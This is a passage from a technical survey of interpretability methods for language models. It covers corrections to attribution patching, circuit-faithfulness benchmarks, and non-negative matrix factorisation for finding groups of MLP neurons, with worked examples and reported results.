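In the example above, the change in weight is now −0.88, as it should be. Making this correction for every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes.

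To counter cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the indirect effect in the example runs through a single layer of a 24-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, and the average over all layers is about 0.11, five times the plain estimate. This average has no sign and no longer predicts the effect of any patch, but it ranks the component higher. The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

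Kramár and colleagues also describe a way to check for important components that AtP* still misses. They set aside the top-scoring components (1,024 in one test) and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that leave it out. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among the remaining components. The bound assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, so it is least reliable for components that perform the same function.

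Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the backward pass more thoroughly. They replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its input. The coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats several varying quantities as constants:

- the factor by which layer normalisation rescales a vector;
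- the attention weights;
- the factor by which a smooth activation function, such as GELU, multiplies its input.

When two varying quantities are multiplied, as in gated MLP blocks, the method gives each half the credit. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gradient and RelP estimates with the results of activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the IOI task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the seven other models they tried, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Nanda had found that gradients fail on the residual stream because rescaling cancels any change along the vector's own direction. RelP removes that problem by holding the rescaling factor constant.

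The improvement is large, but it was measured on the outputs of whole MLP blocks and whole residual-stream vectors, not on single neurons or residual-stream dimensions. Correlation also ignores scale, so scores that were all half the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it. Because the rule for attention holds the attention weights fixed, a neuron's score omits its influence on where later heads attend, even if the neuron has no other effect. RelP also would not correct the estimate for the component in the first example, because the factor it holds constant is zero at h = 0.

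### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang leave the gradient as it is and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ for the change in activation, the error is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. For a single neuron it is one number, and the first term is half that number times the square of the change. Φ is everything left over. If the Hessian changes smoothly along the way, Φ grows no faster than the cube of the change, so for small patches the Hessian term makes up most of the error. Adding it to the estimate gives the corrected version:

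Δ̂_corrected = Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

The formula needs only the product Hδ, not the full matrix H, and this product can be computed by differentiating the gradient in the direction of the patch. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this took just under three times as long as plain attribution patching.

For large patches, they divide the change into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and Hessian at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error is then proportional to 1/K². The attention weight from the earlier example shows why the steps are necessary. In both rows below, the patch lowers z by 10.

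| Patch | True change in weight | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z from 8 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 | −0.02 | −0.95 |
| z from 3 to −7 | −0.95 | −0.45 | −2.50 | −0.97 |

At z = 8 the curvature is as tiny as the gradient, so the single-step correction barely changes the estimate. At z = 3 the curve has begun to bend downwards, and the correction extrapolates that bend, predicting a fall of 2.5 in a weight that cannot fall by more than 1. With five steps, both estimates are within 8% of the true values.

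Both patterns appear in real models. Zhang and Wang calculated the average error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
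| Llama 3.1 8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, the single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that were too large for the quadratic approximation to be accurate, as in the second row of the example. With five steps, the error fell below that of plain attribution patching.

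The results on factual completion are harder to explain. Averaging the gradient along one head's own path from the original to the alternative activation should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer. Yet with ten steps this average still left an error of 41% in Gemma 2 2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or something other than curvature is adding to the error. A second-order correction would not help much in either case. (Averaging along each head's own path is also slow: with ten steps it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. EAP-IG avoids that cost by moving all the activations together, but it then no longer estimates the effect of patching one head.)

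The harm from a bad estimate depends on where it places the component in the ranking. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small (L4H11) detects repeated tokens and belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers found by hand for the IOI task. Its true effect is 0.765, the 7th largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The single-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, recovering about two-fifths of the missing effect, and moved the head up to 12th.

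Zhang and Wang also turn the Hessian term into a warning sign, the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

R is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. The estimate is probably sound if R is near zero, but the error may be as large as the estimate if R is near 1. L4H11 has an R of 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest. On heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two-thirds of those were fine. R contains the same Hessian term as the single-step correction, so calculating R also gives the correction. R is useful for deciding where to use further steps or real patches. The saturated head at z = 8 has an R of 5, so R can flag a bad estimate even where the single-step correction doesn't fix it.

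AtP* did less well in the same study. On Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the single-step correction reduced it to 1.0%. But Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe its treatment of cancellation differently from Kramár and colleagues, so the comparison may understate how well AtP* works.

### What the corrections add for MLP neurons

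An MLP neuron has a value before its activation function and a value after it. Patching either value has the same effect, because fixing the function's input also fixes its output. The gradient estimates of that effect differ, however, because only the earlier value has to pass through the function. Zhang and Wang report the median error of each estimate.

| Model and value scored | Attribution patching | One second-order step |
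|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M, after it | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, before the activation function | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, after it | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Researchers should therefore score neurons after the activation function, where this field usually defines a neuron's activation. This takes no extra compute and removes more error than the Hessian does. After that, a second-order correction for neurons is hardly worth the extra compute, which is better used on more prompt pairs or on real patches. Zhang and Wang give similar advice. However, a median error of 4% still allows large errors on some neurons, which can then be ranked wrongly. Pythia's MLP blocks are also simpler than the gated blocks of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, so these results may not carry over to them.

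### Correcting the estimates with a few real patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, worked on neurons in gated models, and they used activation patching itself to find the errors. Their method relies on a regularity: on a single prompt, many neurons have errors of the same sign. For each layer they

1. rank the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups;
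2. patch a small sample drawn evenly from the groups, and note the error of each estimate;
3. add the median of these errors to the estimate of every neuron they have not patched;
4. spend the rest of a budget of 256 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, replacing those estimates with the true effects.

The natural alternative is to use all the running time on step 4. With the same running time, the sampling method's average error was 17 to 26% lower than this alternative's in Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, and 14 to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the results got worse in eight of nine settings, and the error almost doubled on the IOI task in Gemma.

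The correction helps less than these percentages suggest when the goal is to list the most important neurons. It adds the same amount to every unpatched estimate, so it cannot change the order of their signed scores. In Gemma, both methods found the ten neurons with the largest effects almost perfectly. The correction is useful when the sizes of the effects matter, for example when a researcher adds up the effects of thousands of small contributors.

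Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured each attention head's typical error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's average score on others. On factual completion, this removed 75 to 79% of the error in two Qwen models. On the IOI task in one of those models, it raised the error by 52%, probably because they had measured each head only on prompts where its estimate was among the largest, so the errors they recorded were not typical. Even where the method works, the measurements take so much computation that it is worthwhile only with at least 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a study of 300 minimal pairs, it would be better to patch the top-ranked heads directly.

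### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

All these corrections aim to predict what happens when a researcher patches one component and leaves the others alone. A claim that a set of components carries out a task requires a different experiment, which keeps the set and replaces everything else at once. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, scores methods by this second experiment. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

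f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the metric of the intact model, m(C) is the metric when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the alternative prompt, and m(∅) is the metric when every part of the model does. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model. The benchmark measures f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

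The CMD scores below come from the tasks and models on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (mixed embeddings) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

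Activation patching measures the effect of each edge exactly, but in Qwen it produced much worse circuits than the gradient methods that approximate it. This may be partly because activation patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. They also point out that the exact effects of single edges don't necessarily predict the effect of changing many edges together.

The earlier example of two activations, either of which is enough for the right answer, shows how this can happen. Noising only one leaves the answer right, so each gets an exact score of zero. A circuit made from the top exact scores therefore leaves out both and fails. The averaged gradient gives each a score of ½, which keeps them in the circuit.

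Zhang and Wang's experiments also suggest that a method designed to find more faithful circuits can be less accurate at estimating individual effects. In their tests, GIM, which alters the gradient through the softmax to find such circuits, was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating single-head effects on 12 of 13 tasks. But better estimates often lead to better circuits. Five-step second-order scores for edges beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of the six settings they report. The exception was the IOI task in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG had the best CPR and plain EAP had the best CMD.

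The choice of replacement values also matters. Methods that score edges with values from the alternative prompt do better on the benchmark than methods that use means, as expected, since the test itself uses alternative values. Across the five Llama 3.1 8B tasks for which Arora and colleagues list scores, EAP's CMD averages 0.08 with alternative values and 0.15 with means.

A learned mask evaluates edges together instead of measuring the effect of each component separately. It gives every edge an adjustable weight between "keep" and "replace", and gradient descent tunes the weights so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few edges as possible. In 2025, the mask that Mueller and colleagues tested was no better overall than EAP-IG, even though this approach should suit the benchmark well, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. EAP-IG with mixed embeddings had the best average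 on both measures. In a competition on the same benchmark later that year, the successful entries mostly refined existing scoring methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report gains from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

Masks have since overtaken gradients. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score S_i for each component and train the scores on circuits of all sizes together. Every training step picks a random size k and turns the scores into mask values:

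α_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S_i + c_k)))

The constant c_k makes the values α_i sum to k. Each component outputs a blend of its ordinary value, with weight α_i, and its value on the alternative prompt, with weight 1 − α_i. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. A larger k raises every α_i, so smaller circuits are contained in larger ones. After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's scores match, on average, those from a version of integrated gradients. Only later steps let each component's score adapt to the others.

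In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution ranked first on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The score is good evidence that the method finds helpful components, but such a circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

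Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for weighting circuit sizes linearly, which means that half of the range it covers consists of circuits with more than half of the model's edges. Even a random ordering collects about 0.25 in that half, because the circuit grows until it includes everything. They propose a measure called compactness, which records how often a circuit still makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one and gives small circuits much more weight. Compactness is the more relevant test for locating an ability in a few hundred neurons, and Matryoshka attribution's lead is much smaller on it. In its standard form, the method is ahead of integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly behind for others. The learned scores and the weaker gradient methods pick out largely the same attention heads and differ mainly on the MLP blocks.

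## Non-negative matrix factorisation: grouping dimensions that act together

Unlike attribution patching, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) sorts MLP neurons into groups, using only a table of how active each neuron was on many inputs.

### Splitting a table into two smaller ones

Let A be such a table for one layer, with a row for every MLP neuron and a column for every input. An input here is one token in its context, so a 20-token sentence supplies 20 columns. NMF looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

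A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a factor, a list of weights showing how much each neuron contributes. The matching row of Y gives the factor's strength on every input. With 14,336 neurons, 4,000 inputs and 100 factors, Z and Y together hold 1.8 million numbers, while A holds 57 million. The product ZY can only come close to A if the neurons' activity repeats in a limited number of patterns.

Here is an invented example with four neurons and four words.

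| | "keys" | "tables" | "money" | "coins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce this table exactly: (2, 1, 0, 0), which contains neurons 1 and 2, and (0, 0, 3, 1), which contains neurons 3 and 4. They have these strengths:

| | "keys" | "tables" | "money" | "coins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
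| Factor 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The column for "coins" is half of factor 1 plus the whole of factor 2, which gives (1, 0.5, 3, 1). A researcher who looked at the words might label the factors "plural" and "money", but the calculation does not produce those labels.

### Why the parts only add

Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way to compress a table, also writes A as a product of two smaller tables, but it allows negative numbers in both. It picks the direction that captures as much of the data as possible, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For the table above, and without the usual first step of subtracting each neuron's mean, the two directions are proportional to (2, 1, 6, 2) and (8, 4, −3, −1). They also reproduce the table exactly. "Keys", for example, is

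1/9 × (2, 1, 6, 2) + 2/9 × (8, 4, −3, −1) = (2, 1, 0, 0)

Neuron 3 is inactive on "keys", but both directions include it. The first contributes +6/9 and the second −6/9, which cancel. Anyone who read the first direction as a group would conclude that all four neurons belong together. Lee and Seung's *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* motivates the method by contrasting it with PCA, which "uses cancellations to generate variability".

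If no entry of Z or Y can be negative, one factor cannot cancel another. A factor present on "keys" cannot contain neuron 3, because no other factor could bring the neuron's activation back to zero. Every zero in the data therefore forces zeros in the factors, and the factors tend to become separate parts that add up to the whole.

### Finding the factors

The standard objective is the squared error, summed over every neuron d and input j:

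E = Σ_dj (A_dj − Σ_f Z_df Y_fj)²

Lee and Seung minimise it by starting from positive random numbers and alternating two updates:

Y_fj ← Y_fj × (ZᵀA)_fj / (ZᵀZY)_fj

Z_df ← Z_df × (AYᵀ)_df / (ZYYᵀ)_df

In the first update, the numerator measures how well factor f matches the real activations on input j, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction has too little of the factor, the ratio exceeds 1 and the strength rises. Each update multiplies a positive number by a ratio of positive numbers, so the result stays positive without a separate step to enforce the constraint.

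Suppose Z already contains the two correct factors and every strength starts at 1. For factor 1 on "coins", the numerator is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the denominator is 5, so the strength becomes 0.5. On "money", the numerator is 0, so the strength becomes 0. A single update gives all eight correct strengths here because the factors share no neurons. In practice, Z is also unknown, and it may take thousands of rounds of updates.

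Lee and Seung proved that neither update can increase the error. But the error is convex only in Z alone or in Y alone, not in both together, so the updates may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

### Asking for fewer non-zero entries

Non-negativity tends to produce zeros but doesn't guarantee many. Sparse NMF also requires more zeros, which researchers commonly impose in one of three ways.

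An L1 penalty adds the sum of the entries, times a constant λ, to the error. With a penalty on the strengths, the objective becomes E + λ Σ_fj Y_fj, and a small strength stays above zero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The length of each factor has to stay fixed, because otherwise dividing Y by a thousand and multiplying Z by a thousand would shrink the penalty without changing the fit.

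Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, sets the level of sparseness directly. In the form that *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) gives, the sparseness of a vector x with n entries is

sh(x) = (√n − Σ|x_d| / √(Σx_d²)) / (√n − 1)

The sparseness measure is 1 when only one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries are equal. For (2, 1, 0, 0) it is 0.66. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its sparseness. After each step, the algorithm moves the vectors to the sparseness the researcher requested. But the researcher has to know what level to request, and *Minimum description length as an objective function for non-negative matrix factorization* (2019) recommends the approach only for people with a specific goal.

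The crudest method keeps only the largest entries of each factor and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of 1%, each factor in a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 143 nonzero entries. This limit fixes the size of the group in advance, so the algorithm returns about 143 neurons whether the real pattern involves 20 or 2,000.

All three methods can act on either table. Sparsity in Z means that each factor contains few neurons, and sparsity in Y means that each input uses few factors. Neither implies the other. For example, a factor with only three neurons might be present on every token. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which describes a method for erasing a concept from a model, uses both kinds. It keeps the largest strengths when factorising the embeddings, and the largest neuron weights when factorising MLP activations, because there the aim is a short list of neurons whose weights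 can then be edited. A claim about location also needs a short list of neurons, and therefore sparsity in Z.

### When only one answer fits

Two changes to a factorisation never matter. The factors can come in any order, and doubling a factor while halving its strengths leaves the product unchanged. The serious problem is a second solution with different groups. For any invertible matrix Q,

ZY = (ZQ)(Q⁻¹Y)

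so the fit is equally good with ZQ as the factors. If both new tables happen to be non-negative, the data give no reason to prefer one solution to the other.

The worked example has no such alternative solution, partly because "keys" and "money" are pure inputs, on which only one factor acts. Suppose the researcher had instead collected three words that all mixed the factors, with strengths (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). Their activations would be (4, 2, 3, 1), (2, 1, 6, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 1). The original factors would still fit, but the first two of these columns would also work as factors, because the third is one-third of their sum. Those factors would put all four neurons in both groups instead of splitting them into two separate pairs.

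Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain this geometrically. Each input is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' activations. The non-negative combinations of the factors form a cone, which must contain every point and stay within the region where all coordinates are non-negative. If the points lie well inside that region, there is room to tilt the cone's edges, and each tilt that keeps to these limits gives another solution. Pure inputs stop the cone from getting narrower, and neurons that belong to only one factor stop it from getting wider. The theorems in *Theorems on Positive Data*, by Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), imply that both are necessary when there are two factors, so each factor needs an input on which it acts alone and a neuron that the other factor doesn't use.

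Donoho and Stodden tested the idea on 256 small pictures of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs. Each limb could take four positions, and the pictures covered every combination. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. Because the torso is in every picture, the algorithm can divide it among the limbs without affecting the fit. For the same reason, an MLP neuron that is equally active on every token can appear in groups unrelated to it.

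Later theorems guarantee a unique factorisation under weaker conditions. The classic condition, separability, requires a pure input for every factor. The "sufficiently scattered" condition, which *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains, requires only that the inputs be spread widely enough, with each factor absent from some of them. Laurberg and colleagues constructed a table with no zeros that has a unique factorisation. But these guarantees require both the strengths and the factors to meet the conditions, which *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers unlikely in practice. The strengths often meet them because they are sparse, but the factors often don't, and sparse NMF is partly meant to make up for this.

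Pure inputs are hard to find in language, because even a single word has a part of speech, a topic and a position in the sentence, and any of these may activate its own neurons. So when a factorisation of a language model returns a group of neurons, the theorems usually can't rule out other groups that fit just as well.

### How many factors, on what scale, from which start

The researcher has to choose the number of factors, usually called k, so that it is large enough to keep different patterns separate but not so large that it splits a single pattern. The error is a poor guide, because the best achievable error never rises as k grows. In the worked example, the best single factor leaves 32% of the sum of squares unexplained, and two factors fit perfectly. Three factors also fit perfectly, but one such solution puts neurons 1 and 2 in separate factors even though they always rise and fall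 together.

The factorisation also depends on scale. The objective squares the errors, so neurons with large activations dominate it. Neuron 3 contributes 18 of the table's total of 31.25, while neuron 2 contributes 2.25. A neuron's influence on the residual stream also depends on the length of its output vector, which the table doesn't include. A weakly active neuron with a long output vector can therefore have a large effect on the model but little effect on the factorisation. Rescaling the rows beforehand changes how much each neuron contributes to the objective, and generally changes the factors too.

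Different random starts can also lead to different solutions, so researchers commonly run the algorithm many times and keep the best fit. Laurberg and colleagues used 100 starting points in one of their examples. The best fit among 100 runs may still not be the best possible, and finding it doesn't show whether the runs agree on the groups.

### Negative activations and semi-NMF

MLP activations can be negative, and plain NMF cannot represent a table with negative entries. GPT-2's activation function can output small negative values. In the gated blocks of Llama and Gemma, each activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative.

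One way to handle negative activations is to set them to zero, as the *NMF* tool does in Ecco, a software library for inspecting language models. The tool puts the neurons of all layers in one table and factorises it after removing the negative values. For example, it can reduce the 18,000 neurons of the small model DistilGPT-2 to 32 factors. Removing negative values loses little information with GPT-2's activation function, but it could discard much of the signal in a gated block.

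Ding, Li and Jordan (2010), in *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations*, drop the constraint on one table instead. In semi-NMF, A and Z may contain any numbers and only the strengths Y have to be non-negative. A factor can then say that neuron 1 goes up while neuron 2 goes down. It can be present or absent on an input, but the reconstruction never subtracts it. The update for Z becomes ordinary least squares:

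Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The update for Y still multiplies by a ratio:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Multiplication (⊙) and division are both entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, and [X]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. Sorting the terms by sign ensures that the numerator and denominator are both non-negative.

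The drawback is that factors can cancel each other again. If factor 1 in the worked example becomes (2, 1, −3, −1) and factor 2 stays (0, 0, 3, 1), then with strengths of 1 for both factors on "keys", neuron 3 gets −3 + 3 = 0, and the activations for the other words can be reproduced as well. Donoho and Stodden's argument implies that there are always infinitely many solutions if only the strengths have to be non-negative. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions for recovering the true factors in a related problem, but it assumes that the data are a linear mixture of such factors, and nobody knows whether that holds for a transformer's activations.

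Sparsity in Z therefore matters more in semi-NMF than in NMF. A limit of two neurons per factor rules out (2, 1, −3, −1) and leaves the original pair as the only exact solution, but only because two happens to be the right limit.

### Clustering and sparse autoencoders

Clustering also groups inputs by their activations, but puts each input in exactly one group. In the worked example, k-means, the standard algorithm, would put "keys" and "tables" in one cluster and "money" and "coins" in the other. It describes each cluster by its average, which is (0.5, 0.25, 3, 1) for the second cluster. Neurons 1 and 2 appear in this average because "coins" is plural. If we clustered the neurons instead, each neuron could belong to only one group. Factorisation lets an input use several factors and a neuron belong to several groups.

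Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most widely used tool for this purpose in recent years, are a closer relative. An SAE is a small neural network that turns an activation vector a into a list of strengths y and then tries to rebuild a from them:

y = ReLU(W_enc · a + b), a ≈ W_dec · y

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the reconstruction usually includes a second constant. The columns of W_dec correspond to the factors and are called features in SAEs. As in semi-NMF, their entries can have either sign, but the strengths cannot be negative. As *Audible Networks* (2025) notes about a similar network for sound, the encoder matrix W_enc has no counterpart in NMF, which solves for the strengths of each input directly.

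SAEs are practical on a large scale because the encoder computes a new token's strengths with one matrix multiplication, while factorisation has to solve a small optimisation problem. Factorisation also has to store the strengths of all its inputs. In *DUNE* (2026), a study of neurons that respond to several concepts, GPU memory limited a semi-NMF baseline to 400,000 tokens. But an encoder can get the strengths wrong even when the features are good. Barez and colleagues cite comparisons in which older methods that solve for the strengths sometimes found better features than SAEs.

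SAEs also usually impose sparsity on the strengths, so each token activates few features, but a feature may involve every neuron. Many SAEs work on the residual stream or on an MLP block's output, where the features aren't lists of neurons. Factorising the neurons' activations and requiring Z to be sparse is a more direct way to find which neurons a group contains.

### Factors in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

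Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) carried out the main test of this approach on language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, published at ACL in July 2026. They applied semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Interpretability researchers had already used factorisation to find visual concepts such as eyes and noses in image models. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes one such method, CRAFT, which extracts concepts and then estimates how important each one is to the model's decision.

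The data set had only 200 sentences. The researchers drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They recorded the MLP activations on every token and factorised each layer separately, with k set to 100, 200, 300 or 400. After every update they kept only the largest 1% of the weights in each factor by absolute value, or 5% in GPT-2, which has narrower layers.

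Their first test, concept detection, checks whether a factor responds to anything a person could name:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the contexts on which the factor is strongest and describes what they have in common.
2. It writes five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones.
3. The researchers run the sentences through the model and measure the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the factor and the activations at each token.
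4. They take the highest similarity in each sentence and average these values within each set.
5. The score is the logarithm of the first average divided by the second.

In most layers of all three models, more than 75% of the factors had a positive score. The factors did about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, or better, and they beat SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of features. These are the average scores for Llama, with two settings for the share of neurons that each factor keeps:

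| Layer | 1% of neurons kept | 10% of neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.98 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.99 means the similarity is about 20 times as high on the matching sentences, while 0.48 means it is only 1.6 times as high. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer scores so well because little attention has happened by then, so the activations mix fewer concepts. Some concepts are very simple. For example, one factor in Llama responds to the word "resonate".

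The results on new sentences show that the factors generalise beyond the original 200. But the instructions for the neutral sentences specified a completely unrelated topic, so a factor labelled "Monday" would pass even if it responded to any mention of time. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a factor is specific to its label.

In the second test, steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified one factor while the model continued the prompt "I think that". They tried seven intensities, each with the factor and with its negative, and generated eight continuations for every combination. GPT-4o-mini gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best intensity, so it is low if either rating is low.

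| Layer | 1% of neurons kept | 10% of neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

These are again averages for Llama. In both Llama and Gemma, the factors steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that averages the activations on 72 sentences with a concept and subtracts the average on 72 sentences without it. This is impressive because difference-in-means requires the concept to be specified in advance and the factorisation doesn't. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the supervised average also picks up whatever else the 72 sentences have in common.

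The absolute scores are modest, though, averaging 0.45 out of a possible 2 even in the best layer. In the later layers, GPT-4o-mini judged the text against a description drawn from the tokens that the factor most directly raises or lowers in the output, so the test there partly checks whether amplifying a factor produces the words it directly promotes. Every method was scored this way, so this affects what the scores mean more than how the methods compare.

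The comparison with SAEs also has problems. The SAEs trained on the 200 sentences had far less data than SAEs normally get. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them to find good settings, but weak sparsity penalties left the features too dense and strong ones left many features unused. The public SAEs were trained on plenty of data, but the test used 100 of their features chosen at random. The results show that semi-NMF works better when data are scarce and the number of factors is small. Shafran and colleagues tested no more than 500 factors, and Barez and colleagues say that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited.

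The experiments can't show whether a group's real size is nearer 1% or 10% of the neurons. Shafran and colleagues call 1% the best setting on both tests, but on detection 10% has the higher average in four of the six layers. In steering, 1% scores higher in every case, but the margins are small compared with the variation between factors. A Llama factor of 143 neurons therefore performs about as well as one of 1,434.

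Increasing the number of factors, k, generally improved detection, but in layer 12 of Gemma it made detection worse. Shafran and colleagues suspect that k had exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. Random starts and starts based on k-means reached similar scores, but random starts took 3,325 rounds on average, compared with 1,484 for k-means.

### Neurons that several factors share

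A neuron can belong to more than one factor, so Shafran and colleagues looked for structure among the factors by counting the neurons that pairs of them shared. They factorised activations from 200 sentences about units of time. The factors for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, which overlapped little with randomly chosen factors. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays.

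They then tested the groups in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that". They amplified the core in one run and, in each of seven others, the neurons exclusive to one day's factor. The table shows how the logits of the day names changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
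| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The core raises the model's output for every day of the week by a similar amount. Each day's exclusive neurons single it out, mostly by lowering the others. Thursday's neurons also raise Wednesday slightly, and Saturday's raise Sunday. This is the paper's best evidence that the division into groups reflects something in the model, because the factorisation used only the activations, yet its groups have clearly different effects on the output.

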